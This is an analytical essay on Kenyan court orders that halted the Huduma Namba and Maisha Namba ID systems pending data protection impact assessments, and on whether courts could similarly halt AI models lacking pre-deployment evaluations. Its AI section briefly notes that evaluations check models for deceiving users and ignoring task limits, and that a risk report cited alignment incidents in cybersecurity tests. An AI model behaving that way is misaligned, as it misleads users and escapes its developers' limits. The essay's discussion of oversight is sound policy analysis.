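# Court orders halting digital systems until an impact assessment is done, and what they show about AI safety evaluations before deployment

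## Impact assessments, court orders and AI evaluations

Kenya's High Court halted a national ID system until the government had assessed the risks to people's data. The court was enforcing a statutory duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of a high-risk system that the responsible organisation must complete before it processes personal data. Accounts of digital identity often group India and Jamaica with Kenya, but neither country's court halted its ID system until an assessment was done. India's Supreme Court restricted the compulsory use of Aadhaar, the country's biometric ID number, while it heard a constitutional challenge, and Jamaica's Supreme Court annulled the ID statute.

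The difference matters to a newer debate about whether courts, if they can stop a government's ID card for lack of an impact assessment, could also stop an AI model for lack of an evaluation. Companies that train the most capable AI models usually test them for dangerous capabilities before release, but much of this testing is voluntary. Whether a court could stop a model depends on what the courts did in the ID cases and on the legal grounds they had.

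### What a national ID system collects

A biometric ID system links a number to measurements of a person's body, usually fingerprints, a face image or iris scans, so that an official or a machine can later check that the person presenting the number is the one who registered. Kenya set out to build a national database of personal and biometric data and to issue unique numbers and cards from it, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*. Most Kenyans knew the scheme, formally the National Integrated Identity Management System, as Huduma Namba. The law behind it also provided for collecting DNA and GPS coordinates, which the High Court found "intrusive and unnecessary" in January 2020, as Privacy International's *Data Protection Impact Assessments and ID systems* recounts. Registration began with a thirty-day national drive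 in March 2019, and the government proposed to require the number for public services.

Little of this is easy to reverse. Stolen fingerprints, unlike a stolen bank card, cannot be replaced. Biometric images can also contain information that nobody meant to collect. Biometric Update's *Jamaica's constitutional court strikes down national biometric system* reported that Chief Justice Bryan Sykes noted in the Jamaican case that an iris scan may show signs of illness. Kenya's government had already spent about 10 billion shillings (roughly US$90 million) on the Huduma card scheme and issued more than 10 million cards by the time the High Court ruled against it in October 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*.

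People who never enrolled cannot get services from public offices that require the number. The Nubians, a Kenyan minority, feared becoming "legally invisible" to the state, according to The Conversation's *Why Kenya's digital ID roll-out must face up to data protection risks*. A court order issued after enrolment can stop further processing and perhaps force the deletion of records, but it cannot restore everyone to their earlier position, which is the practical case for requiring the assessment first.

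### What a DPIA contains

The common model is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must carry it out. For a national ID card, the controller is normally a ministry or a state agency.

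Three kinds of processing always count as "high risk", a term with no numerical definition. The first is extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The second is large-scale processing of criminal records or of sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification. The third is large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. National data protection authorities must publish lists of further cases.

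An impact assessment has to describe the planned processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. For an ID card, assessing necessity might mean asking whether the ministry needs iris scans as well as fingerprints. The risks would include leaks, misuse, and manual labourers missing benefit payments because the scanner cannot read their worn fingertips.

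So the party that wants the project to go ahead writes the DPIA. The GDPR tempers this only a little. The controller must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and must seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". It must also check that practice still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. Article 35 does not require the controller to publish the assessment. Under an exception in the same article, the controller normally need not make an assessment if a specific law governs the processing and lawmakers already made one when they adopted that law. This exception could matter a good deal for state systems.

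If the assessment indicates a high risk, in practice one that remains high after the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. If the authority thinks the processing would break the regulation, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend this by six weeks in a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its enforcement powers, which include banning the processing. Controllers have an incentive to rate the remaining risk as low, because they then need not consult the authority.

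Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 follows this model, with much the same trigger and the same four contents, almost word for word. It also makes the report due sixty days before the processing. The section's text appears in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021).

Article 35 and section 31 both impose a procedural duty on the controller to carry out an assessment, but that duty does not by itself determine the outcome. Privacy International wants the assessment done at the concept stage, before anyone has chosen a database design or type of biometrics, when it could weed out proposals whose risks outweigh their benefits. This is a sensible aim, but neither provision requires it. Both require the assessment only before processing starts, and by then a ministry may have signed the contracts.

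### The orders a court can make

In a judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that in England and Wales, a body that loses may make the same decision again if it follows the law in doing so. For example, a council that closes a library without a legally required consultation can lose in court, hold the consultation, and then close the library.

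Only a person or body with standing, the right to bring the claim, can start such a case. A regular user of the library would have standing, but someone who has never visited the town might not. Courts have come to apply the test generously to campaign groups. In the Huduma card case, the High Court of Kenya accepted a claim from the Katiba Institute, a constitutional research and litigation body, even though the institute had no personal data of its own at stake.

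Because cases can take months or years, courts also make interim orders, which last only until the judge decides the case or an application within it. Late in 2023 a Kenyan judge paused Maisha Namba, the successor to Huduma Namba, after finding that the challenge raised "an arguable case" (quoted from the ruling in Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Suspends Rollout of New Digital IDs*). The pause covered the card, the personal number and the population register until there was a DPIA, according to TechCabal's *Kenya suspends digital IDs amid data protection concerns* (2023). The judge had not yet decided whether the government had broken the law. Kenyan lawyers use the term "conservatory order" for an interim order that preserves a situation while a court hears a constitutional claim. A final order, such as the one that quashed the Huduma card rollout in 2021, comes after the full hearing and settles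 the dispute, subject to appeal.

Kenyan courts still use the old names for final orders in judicial review. The Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Kenya National Examination Council v Republic* (1997) explains these orders in a dispute over school examination results that the council had cancelled for alleged cheating. Certiorari quashes a decision that a public body has already made, and the pupils needed this order to overturn the cancellation. Mandamus compels a body to perform a legal duty. For example, if a licensing court ignores an application to sell liquor, a judge can order it to decide the application, but not to grant the licence. Prohibition forbids a future act, such as an announced plan to cancel the results of candidates who do not support the government. The pupils lost because they had asked for prohibition and mandamus, and neither can undo a past decision. English courts now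 call the three orders quashing, mandatory and prohibiting orders, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *Judicial review*.

Under that 1997 judgment, a judge can use mandamus to make a ministry carry out a DPIA, but not to tell the ministry what to conclude. The court also described all three orders as available only against public bodies, whereas the leading AI developers are private companies.

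A strike-down is a ruling that a statute is unconstitutional and without legal effect. If a court strikes down a law that lets the police search homes without a warrant, the police lose that power, however carefully they had planned to use it. Jamaica's ID judgment was a strike-down. An impact assessment cannot revive a struck-down statute, so the government has to go back to parliament for a new one.

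### What AI developers test before release

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests run on an AI model before its developer releases or uses it. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or speed up AI research. Others check for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users or ignoring limits on a task. Testers also attack the model's safeguards to see how easily a user can get round its refusals and filters.

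Developers do much of this evaluation themselves. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic covered biological risks, cyber capabilities, automated AI research and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). It rated the alignment-related risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Like an organisation carrying out a DPIA, Anthropic was assessing a project it wanted to proceed with.

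Outside testers work on terms the developer agrees to. The nonprofit METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a public competition in AI research and development. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic was complying with its own risk thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 on similar terms and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers.

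Anthropic had still more control over a review of one section of its company-wide risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions and expected different terms for future work. Still, readers of such a review depend on the developer choosing not to use these powers.

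Governments test models too. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards so that testers could examine the underlying capabilities.

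The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for a further voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers and also has authority over the classified standard for deciding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this overlap because no outside expert can catch errors. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

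Companies can also withhold voluntary access. That same month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute did publish tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

A ministry can carry out a DPIA for an ID system on paper, before it collects any fingerprints, but testers need an existing model to evaluate. By the time they have one, the developer has done at least some of the training and may already be using the model internally. A court that forbids "deployment" would have to specify which of these activities it means.

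### Five parts of a court-enforced assessment

A court can enforce an assessment, whether of an ID system or an AI model, only if the law requires one and someone entitled to sue is willing to do so. A judge who reviews lawfulness can do little about a test that a company was free to skip. Suing should not be left to the regulator. In the Huduma card case, Kenya's Data Commissioner, who is responsible for the Data Protection Act, argued in court that section 31 did not apply to data the state had collected before the Act.

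The court then needs an order that stops the system. With mandamus alone, the ministry might complete the assessment while still issuing cards, so the court has to quash the decision, forbid the next step or grant an interim stay. The order's timing matters as much as its wording, because a late order can undo little.

A standard for judging the assessment is harder to supply. A judge doesn't need such a standard to find a breach when a ministry has made no assessment. When the ministry has produced a thin one, the judge must decide whether a few pages of assertion satisfy the statute, without judging whether the project is a good idea. A court would face the same difficulty with an AI model, because ten days of access and five tasks might be a serious evaluation for one purpose and a token one for another, and the court would need some basis for telling which.

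Finally, the order needs a condition for resuming, which could be the completion of the assessment, a regulator's approval of it, or the court's own acceptance that it is adequate. Some of these are much more demanding than others. Kenya's High Court chose the least demanding in 2021, when it ordered the government to carry out a data protection impact assessment before going on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* reported that the ministry did so without at first making the document public, and predicted that the rollout would continue unless another challenge succeeded.

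## How Kenya's High Court quashed the Huduma card rollout

Huduma Namba began with the Statute Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act, which came into force on 18 January 2019 and changed several unrelated laws. One was the Registration of Persons Act, which governs identity cards. Its new section 9A created a population register to serve as the single source of personal information on every citizen and registered foreigner. Officials would fill the register partly from other government databases and use it to issue almost every official document, from birth certificates and refugee cards to passports and driving licences. Keeping the data secure was one of the system's ten functions under the section, but Kenya had no general data protection law at the time.

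Enrolment started on 15 March 2019, eight weeks after the amendment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Three organisations challenged the scheme in the High Court: the Nubian Rights Forum, the Kenya Human Rights Commission (a non-governmental group) and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights (a state body). Three judges heard the petitions together. In April 2019 they declined to stop the enrolment, but issued interim orders barring the government from making it compulsory, refusing services to unregistered people, or collecting DNA or GPS coordinates. The state therefore gathered most of its data before any court had ruled on whether the system was lawful.

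### The condition set in January 2020

The court decided *Nubian Rights Forum v Attorney General* on 30 January 2020, and the government won much of the case. Privacy International, which gave a witness statement supporting the Nubian Rights Forum, reports that the judges found biometric data necessary for identification and held that the system as such did not violate the right to privacy. But the court declared the provisions requiring DNA and GPS coordinates unconstitutional and void. The government had no practical means of processing either for the whole population, and no specific legislation set out safeguards for collecting them.

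The government was "at liberty to proceed" with the rest of the system, and to use the data it had already collected, provided that it first enacted "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". The Data Protection Act had come into force on 25 November 2019, while the case was still undecided, but the judges did not think a new statute was enough without implementation and enforcement. They also found that the Act applied to the data collected under the scheme, a finding that mattered a great deal the following year.

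The order did not mention an impact assessment or name anyone to certify that the new framework was comprehensive enough. The government could therefore decide this for itself, and critics who disagreed would have to sue again.

### From the regulations to the first cards

In October 2020 the government published two sets of regulations. One recognised the new system as the primary source of identification in Kenya, and the other dealt with personal data held by civil registration bodies. The second set's only provision on impact assessments was that a registration body may carry one out where section 31 of the Data Protection Act requires it. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this gave these bodies too much discretion.

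Kenya's first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office on 16 November 2020. Two days later the interior minister, Fred Matiang'i, announced that the "long awaited Huduma Card is finally here". His statement, which the High Court quoted in part, listed Kassait's swearing-in among the requirements the government had fulfilled and promised a phased national rollout from 1 December. President Uhuru Kenyatta and his wife, Margaret, received the first cards, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*. The government treated her appointment as clearance to proceed, before she could plausibly have reviewed anything.

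Katiba Institute and Yash Pal Ghai, a constitutional scholar who had registered for the scheme, applied to the High Court in a motion dated 24 November. They asked the court to quash the rollout decision, order a DPIA, and prohibit the rollout until the government had completed one. They argued that the ministers had breached section 31 and defied the condition set in January.

The Data Protection Act defines processing broadly, to include collecting, storing, retrieving, using and disclosing personal data. Section 31 requires an organisation to consult the Data Commissioner if its assessment indicates a high risk, but the project need not wait for her approval. According to the judge's summary of their case, the ministers did not deny that a national biometric register was risky enough to need an assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the judge made no finding on the point. The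 parties disputed whether section 31 covered this system, given the dates, and who could bring the matter to court.

### Why the institute could sue and the registrant could not

Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act of 2015 bars the High Court from reviewing an administrative decision until the claimant has exhausted the other remedies the law provides. Kassait, an interested party in the case, argued that both claimants had skipped this step. Under the Data Protection Act, a data subject (the person the data describe) can complain to the Commissioner, who must investigate and conclude the matter within ninety days. The 2020 regulations added an earlier stage, a complaint to the registration body itself. Her counsel urged the judge to hold back so that a new institution could build its capacity.

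The claimants replied that a complaint to the Data Commissioner would have been futile. They had filed within days of her appointment, and she had produced no evidence that she then "had a desk, an address, or working space". They also argued that she had taken a rigid position on section 31 and could not decide whether ministers had disobeyed a court.

The judge, Jairus Ngaah, treated the two claimants differently. Ghai was a data subject, so he could have used the complaints procedure. He might have had good reasons not to, but the 2015 Act allowed the court to consider them only if he applied for an exemption, which it can grant in exceptional circumstances. He had not applied, so the judge upheld the Commissioner's objection to his claim.

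Katiba Institute was not a data subject, so it had no right to complain to the Commissioner and no other remedy to exhaust. It still had to show a sufficient interest in the matter. Ngaah relied on English precedent for this, particularly a 1995 case in which the World Development Movement, a pressure group with 7,000 full voting members, challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The English judges let the group sue because the issue was important, no other responsible challenger was likely to appear, and the alleged breach of duty was one a court ought to examine. The High Court placed the institute in the same category, as a public-spirited body raising an issue of public interest.

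The outcome is lopsided because Ghai, whose biometric data the state held, had to take his complaint to a regulator, while the institute, which had no data in the database, could go straight to a judge. This follows from the wording of the two Acts, and the Future of Privacy Forum saw some merit in the court not interfering with a young regulator. But if Ghai had sued alone, the case would have ended there, and his complaint would have gone to an official who argued in court that section 31 did not cover the collection of his data.

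### Why the judge applied section 31 to older data

On the substance, the Commissioner and the ministers both argued that the mass enrolment had ended before the Data Protection Act came into force, so nobody had a duty to carry out a DPIA while it was under way. They said that requiring one afterwards would attach a new obligation to a completed transaction. Kenya's Supreme Court had held that judges must presume Parliament does not intend this.

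Ngaah accepted the presumption that a statute applies to the past only if its text makes that intention apparent or necessarily implies it. He found that implication in the Act's purpose, which, according to its preamble, is to give effect to parts of article 31 of the Constitution. Article 31 protects people from having private information "unnecessarily required or revealed". That right has existed since Kenya adopted the Constitution in 2010, so the state already had a duty to respect it when officials began taking fingerprints in March 2019. On this view, section 31 of the Act did not add to the state's burden.

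The judge also reasoned that the presumption against retroactivity, which protects rights people already hold, favoured the citizens, because theirs were the rights at risk. The state had collected their data with no legal framework to protect them. It "chose to put the cart before the horse", he wrote, and now had to accept that a court would measure its conduct against the law that existed. Drawing on a House of Lords decision, he treated retroactivity as ultimately a question of fairness, which depends on how far back a statute reaches and on the value of the rights it affects. On that question, he wrote that he would "stand with the individual or the citizen against the might of the state".

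Ngaah's second ground was that the ministers and the Commissioner could not reopen a point already decided. The judges in the Nubian case had found that the Act applied to data collected under the scheme, and nobody had suggested that a higher court had overturned them. According to Katiba Institute's lawyers, the government had presented the Data Protection Bill in that case to answer the complaint that Kenya had no data protection law. Yet it was now arguing that the central safeguard in the resulting Act did not apply.

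Ngaah also rejected Kassait's case, which he called "at best, confusing", because she relied on the Act's complaints procedure to have the claimants' case thrown out while denying that section 31 applied to the enrolment. He thought either the whole Act was retrospective or none of it was. This was unfair to her, because courts commonly apply new procedural rules to old disputes while limiting new substantive duties to later conduct. Katiba Institute's own lawyers had cited a 2018 Court of Appeal decision to that effect. A complaint made in November 2020 could therefore fall under the Act even if enrolment in March 2019 did not.

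### The objection to the retroactive reading

The weakest part of the judge's reasoning is his claim that section 31 created no new duty. The Constitution forbids the state to demand private information unnecessarily, but it does not require a ministry to write a report with four prescribed parts and submit it sixty days in advance. A ministry might respect privacy without writing such a report, or write an excellent one and still violate the right. If a statute created no new duty whenever it served an older constitutional right, many statutes would apply retroactively. For example, a law that required employers to file annual pay reports to protect a constitutional right to equality could put a company in breach for not filing them in years before the law existed.

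The wording of section 31 makes the difficulty worse. The organisation must carry out the assessment "prior to the processing", and the report must describe "envisaged" operations. An assessment made in 2021 could not meet those terms for processing in March 2019. Ngaah cited the traditional rule that a court may apply a statute retrospectively if its words would otherwise have no meaning, but section 31 still has meaning if it applies only to systems that an organisation has yet to start.

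The 2020 ruling also gave Ngaah less support than he claimed. The judges in the Nubian case found that the Act applied "to the data collected" under the scheme. Ngaah restated this as a finding that the Act applied to the collection itself, in March 2019. The original words could just as well mean that the Act governed what officials later did with the data.

Some of these objections can be answered. The presumption against retroactive laws mainly protects people who arranged their affairs under the old rules and would suffer if those rules later changed. A government that drafts the rules has a much weaker claim to that protection, and the court was not imposing a fine. Afronomicslaw's *Data Protection Impact Assessment as a Human Rights Duty of State?* (2022) extends the judge's idea, arguing that a state's duty to respect privacy under human rights law could include carrying out a DPIA.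 If so, section 31 only wrote down what Kenya already owed its citizens. But that argument still needs a reason why the right to privacy requires a DPIA rather than some other precaution, and the judge did not give one.

The court could have required an assessment without applying the Act back to March 2019. From December 2020, officials retrieved people's details from the register and printed them on cards. This was processing of personal data, and the Act had been in force for a year, so the court could have held that the ministry needed an assessment before that step. The ministers might have replied that the cards were the last stage of an operation that began before the Act, but that reading would let any organisation escape section 31 permanently by starting before the Act came into force. Katiba Institute had asked only for an assessment before the rollout, so this narrower ground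 would have supported everything it won.

The result therefore seems right, although the judge relied on a riskier argument than he needed. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that his broader reading might also require impact assessments for other information systems built between the Constitution of 2010 and the Act of 2019, if they meet the high-risk test.

### What the order stopped

Ngaah gave judgment on 14 October 2021, 324 days after the date on the motion. The government kept issuing cards in the meantime. The judgment mentions no interim order against the rollout, and its account of the proceedings is mostly directions about written submissions and when to hear the Commissioner's objection.

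The government's figure of more than 10 million cards issued by then may overstate how many people held one. CIPIT's *R v Joe Mucheru and 2 others ex parte Katiba Institute*, a case summary by a law and technology research centre in Nairobi, reports that as of September 2021 the government had processed 9 million cards and people had collected 6 million of them. Officials were probably counting cards still in collection centres. On either count, the government had already largely carried out the "decision to roll out" that the court was reviewing.

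The High Court of Kenya made two orders. The first, certiorari, quashed the decision of 18 November 2020 as "ultra vires", or beyond the ministers' legal powers, because it breached section 31. The second, mandamus, compelled the ministers to conduct a DPIA in accordance with that section "before processing of data and rolling out the Huduma Cards". The judge refused a third order, prohibition, because he did not know whether the rollout had finished and thought the other two orders made a ban unnecessary. He made no order on costs because the case was of substantial public interest.

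The judge halted a national programme without knowing whether it was still running, which suggests the parties had told him little, and his orders were correspondingly general. They set no deadline and did not require the ministry to publish the assessment, the Commissioner to approve it, or anyone to delete the data from 2019. They also did not mention the millions of cards people already held. CIPIT read the orders as suggesting that holders could not use those cards until the government had done the assessment, and that a planned second phase of registration had to stop as well. The Standard reported that the ruling made the cards invalid. The text of the orders does not settle the matter, since a court can quash a decision to issue cards without ruling on the status of each card.

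The reference to section 31 set one fixed period, sixty days between submitting the report and starting the processing. Even if the ministry had submitted its report the day after the judgment, it would have had to wait until the middle of December. The government had planned to require the number for public services after 12 December. On a strict reading, the order made that date impossible for anyone who still needed a card.

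Ngaah also raised a problem that neither side had asked him to resolve. He and two other judges had earlier annulled 23 statutes, including the omnibus Act that created Huduma Namba, because the National Assembly had passed them without involving the Senate. The government had appealed, and he did not know what had become of the appeal. If it failed, the entire system might have no legal basis, with or without an assessment, and he wrote that he shuddered to think the effort put into the case could come to nothing. The Standard's *Court of appeal saves 20 laws invalidated by High Court* reports that the Court of Appeal rescued 20 of the 23 statutes. The three it left void concerned an equalisation fund, savings cooperatives and the medical supplies authority, so the amendment behind Huduma Namba survived.

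### The failed appeal for a stay and the end of the scheme

The government asked the Court of Appeal for a stay, which would suspend the High Court's mandamus during the appeal. A stay would have let it keep issuing cards without an assessment. In March 2022 Justices Agnes Murgor, Mbogholi Msagha and Imana Laibuta refused. According to The Standard's report of the ruling, they found that the government was already complying with the High Court's orders, so there was nothing to suspend. They reasoned that a stay would be "in vain" because it could not "undo what has already been done". They also agreed with Katiba Institute and Ghai that the state had come to court too late.

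This practical answer left the legal dispute unresolved. The judges were deciding only whether to suspend the order, so they did not need to decide whether section 31 could apply to data collected before the Act, and they did not answer the objections to Ngaah's reasoning. The government had weakened its application by starting to do what the order required, but it had little reason to resist. An assessment costs very little compared with the 10.6 billion shillings that, according to The Standard, the state had spent on the programme, and completing one was the quickest way to resume the rollout.

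The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the ministry had finished the assessment. The Court of Appeal said that the state was complying, which could also describe an assessment still in progress. Together, the two accounts suggest that the ministry had at least begun the work within five months of the judgment and had probably completed it. Neither account describes a review of the assessment's quality by the Commissioner or a judge. While the document stayed unpublished, outsiders could not check whether the ministry had examined, for instance, the risk of excluding people without papers, or had only described the system it had already built.

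In principle, then, the Huduma card could have returned in 2022, but it did not, for reasons that were at least partly political. Kenyans elected a new president, William Ruto, that August, and his government replaced the scheme with a successor, Maisha Namba. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes the 2021 judgment as having "ultimately marked the beginning of the end" for Huduma Namba. This is fair as chronology but gives the court too much credit as an explanation, because the judge had asked only for an assessment, and a government that still wanted the card could have produced one and carried on. The months of delay may have made the scheme easier for a new president to abandon, by helping to bring it into an election year unfinished, with millions of cards uncollected and an expensive legal defeat behind it.

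## How Kenya's temporary halts of the Maisha ID were lifted

Maisha Namba, launched in November 2023, replaced both Huduma Namba and the ordinary national ID card. The Standard's *Experts tell court Maisha Namba discriminative threat to privacy* reports that President William Ruto had called Huduma Namba a fraud and said the new scheme would cost 1 billion shillings. TV47's *531,329 new Maisha Cards, 441,301 duplicates issued so far* describes the scheme's four parts: a chip card that expires after ten years, a unique personal number, a digital ID, and a master register built from several existing databases.

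The government enrolled people in the Maisha system as they came to need papers, rather than all at once as in the mass enrolment of 2019. Those enrolled were newborns, 18-year-olds applying for a first ID, and adults replacing a lost card, as Olage (2024) explained in *High Court Suspends Maisha Namba Rollout Amid Privacy Concerns*. An order stopping the Maisha card would therefore also delay people who just wanted an ID, and that delay eventually decided the dispute over whether to halt the card.

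### What a claimant has to show

A claimant who wants a Kenyan court to halt a programme before trial must satisfy the judge on three points. First, the case must be arguable. This is a low bar, because the judge asks only whether the claim deserves a hearing, not whether it will succeed. Second, there must be a real risk that winning at trial would achieve nothing without the order, as when a campaign group sues to save an old theatre and the owner demolishes it before the trial. Third, the order must serve the public interest, so the judge must also consider people outside the case, such as neighbours who would be in danger if the theatre were about to collapse.

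The government can come back with new facts and ask the judge to set the order aside. Judges often grant these orders within days, on the claimant's papers, so the government may not argue its case in full until then.

In an ID case, the second and third points conflict. Every card issued before judgment makes the programme harder to undo, which is a reason to stop it early. But once people depend on the new card for work and services, stopping the programme hurts them immediately, while the harm the claimant fears may be years away or never happen.

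### The December 2023 order and the parallel case

Justice John Chigiti made the first order on 5 December 2023. Katiba Institute, which had won the Huduma card case two years earlier, sought judicial review of the ministry's decision of 1 November to roll out or pilot Maisha Namba. In Kenya a claimant needs the court's permission to bring such a case, and the judge can direct that the permission also suspends the disputed decision, as Chigiti did. Strictly, this was a stay rather than a conservatory order, but it had the same effect.

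Katiba's lawyer, Dudley Ochiel, argued that the interior minister, Kithure Kindiki, was repeating the errors of the Huduma scheme, which required millions of people to register in 2019 and left them with a card that nobody recognised (Muthoni, 2023, *High Court slams break on Maisha Namba roll-out*). The stay barred the ministry from going ahead "before and without" a DPIA under section 31 of the Data Protection Act, so on its face the government could end the stay by completing one.

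On 23 February 2024, after 80 days, Chigiti set the stay aside and sent Katiba's case to the constitutional division of the High Court. The ministry's lawyers had told him that a similar case was before that division and that two judges might reach conflicting decisions, according to Nairobi Leo. The Standard's *High Court lifts order stopping Maisha Namba rollout* gives the same reason. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that he found the DPIA complete or changed his mind about whether Katiba had an arguable case.

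The government also complained that Katiba had not disclosed the other petition (Olage, 2024, *Court Clears Way for Maisha Namba Implementation*). Courts take this seriously because anyone seeking an urgent order is supposed to disclose facts that weaken their own case. But the other petition was probably the one brought by Haki na Sheria Initiative, a Kenyan rights group. Namati's *Kenyan Citizens Who Struggle to Obtain IDs Still Blocked from Enrolling* dates that case to 20 December 2023. If it is the same petition, it did not exist when Chigiti made his order, and Katiba could at most have been slow to mention it afterwards.

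The transfer made sense because two courts should not decide the same dispute separately. Lifting the stay at the same time is harder to justify. Chigiti could have transferred the case and kept the stay in force until the new judge had read the file. Lifting it left the claimants without protection for a reason unrelated to the missing impact assessment, and the ministry was free to print the IDs.

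About 10,000 Kenyans apply for an ID card each day, according to official figures in Biometric Update's *Kenyans suffer huge ID card backlog*. The stay had held up more than 600,000 applications for new and replacement cards, said Julius Bitok, the senior civil servant in charge of immigration and citizen services, as quoted in The Standard's *Bitok welcomes order allowing Maisha Namba rollout*. By April the government had issued about 733,000 Maisha cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya raises issuance targets for digital IDs and passports*. A later official count, reported by TV47, was 972,630 cards, including 441,301 replacements.

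### Eighteen days in July and August 2024

Haki na Sheria asked for its own order on 23 July 2024, the day after a government press statement about the rollout. It argued that bodies outside government might access the data and that the system would further exclude marginalised groups from identification. It also objected to the ten-year expiry date, since people who could not afford to renew might lose proof of their citizenship. Under the ministry's proposals, a first ID, previously free, would cost 300 shillings, and replacing a lost one would cost 1,000 shillings instead of 100, according to Viral Tea's *High Court Allows Rollout Of Maisha Namba*.

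Justice Lawrence Mugambi suspended the rollout on 25 July. According to The Star's *Court rescinds earlier orders blocking maisha namba rollout* (2024), he found the case arguable because gaps in the rollout might lead a court to find it unconstitutional, and he thought the damage would then be hard to repair.

On 1 August, Kindiki's ministry asked Mugambi to reconsider. It said the press statement had given a false picture, because the ministry was continuing a process the courts had already examined, not starting a new mass rollout. Mugambi agreed and set his order aside on 12 August, 18 days after making it. He reasoned that another court had already decided the issue and that stopping the cards was against the public interest.

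### Whether a court had decided the first case

Mugambi's first reason is known in law as *res judicata*, the rule that a party cannot reopen a question that a court has finally decided. The rule spares the winner from having to win the same case again, and it normally binds the parties to the earlier case and anyone whose claim derives from theirs.

Mugambi applied it because Katiba Institute had already brought Judicial Review Application 194 of 2023, which he said mainly asked the court to stop the Maisha card rollout. According to allAfrica, he wrote that the application had been "previously determined on merits" and that "this Court cannot relitigate the same issue".

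The record suggests that Katiba's claim was still undecided. The case Mugambi described matches the one Chigiti had transferred to the constitutional division in February "for hearing and determination", in Nairobi Leo's words. Chigiti would not have sent it there for that purpose if he had already decided it. The Standard reported that in March 2025, seven months after the August ruling, Mugambi himself was hearing expert witnesses in both the Haki na Sheria and Katiba cases. The experts would have had nothing to address in Katiba's case if the earlier decision had disposed of it.

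Mugambi may have meant only that Chigiti had already dealt with whether to halt the rollout before trial. That reading fits his decision to strike out Haki na Sheria's application of 23 July but leave its petition alive. Even so, his reasoning is still flawed. Chigiti had answered that question in Katiba's favour in December, and he later lifted the stay because of the duplicate case. Neither decision found that the rollout should continue. Haki na Sheria was also a different claimant with partly different complaints, about fees, expiry dates and exclusion.

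The first case had almost certainly not been decided on its merits, so this half of the ruling looks mistaken. The public-interest finding was strong enough to support the result on its own.

### What the backlog measured

In the ruling, Mugambi asked which side the public interest favoured. Bitok had told him that 1,215,095 ID applications were waiting as of 31 July, and that the number was growing by 10,000 a day. Bitok also said that people without an ID would miss out on jobs and could not get a driving licence or register a business. Mugambi accepted that suspending registration had "very direct immediate adverse consequences" for a very large number of people, and noted that the ministry could count them daily.

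The July order cannot have caused most of that backlog. It was six days old on 31 July, and six days of applications at 10,000 a day come to about 60,000, or 5 percent of the backlog. The other 1.15 million or so must have built up earlier, partly during Chigiti's stay and partly for reasons unrelated to the courts. By the time of TV47's report, the government was saying that a new printer could produce 30,000 cards a day, three times the daily demand. Even at that rate and with no order in force, the ministry would have needed about two months to clear the queue.

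This makes the figure weaker evidence that the order had caused harm. It is still evidence that keeping the order would cause harm, because everyone in the queue would wait longer while the printer stood idle, regardless of who had caused the backlog. An 18-year-old without an ID is in real difficulty in Kenya, and Mugambi was right to give that weight.

He seems to have treated the choice as all or nothing, though. He could have narrowed the rollout, as the judges in the Nubian case narrowed enrolment in 2019, by letting the ministry print cards for people in the queue while holding back the new personal number and the master register, which raise most of the privacy concerns. He might also have asked whether the ministry could resume issuing the older card until trial. Perhaps it could not, if it had run down its stocks or scrapped the machines, but then the backlog would have resulted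 partly from a choice the ministry made knowing that litigation was pending.

The comparison also favoured the harm that was easier to count. The ministry could count its applicants exactly because they had managed to apply. Haki na Sheria's case concerned people whom officials turn away or subject to extra vetting before they can apply. No daily figure exists for them, and restarting printing did not help them.

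### The assessments and the Data Commissioner

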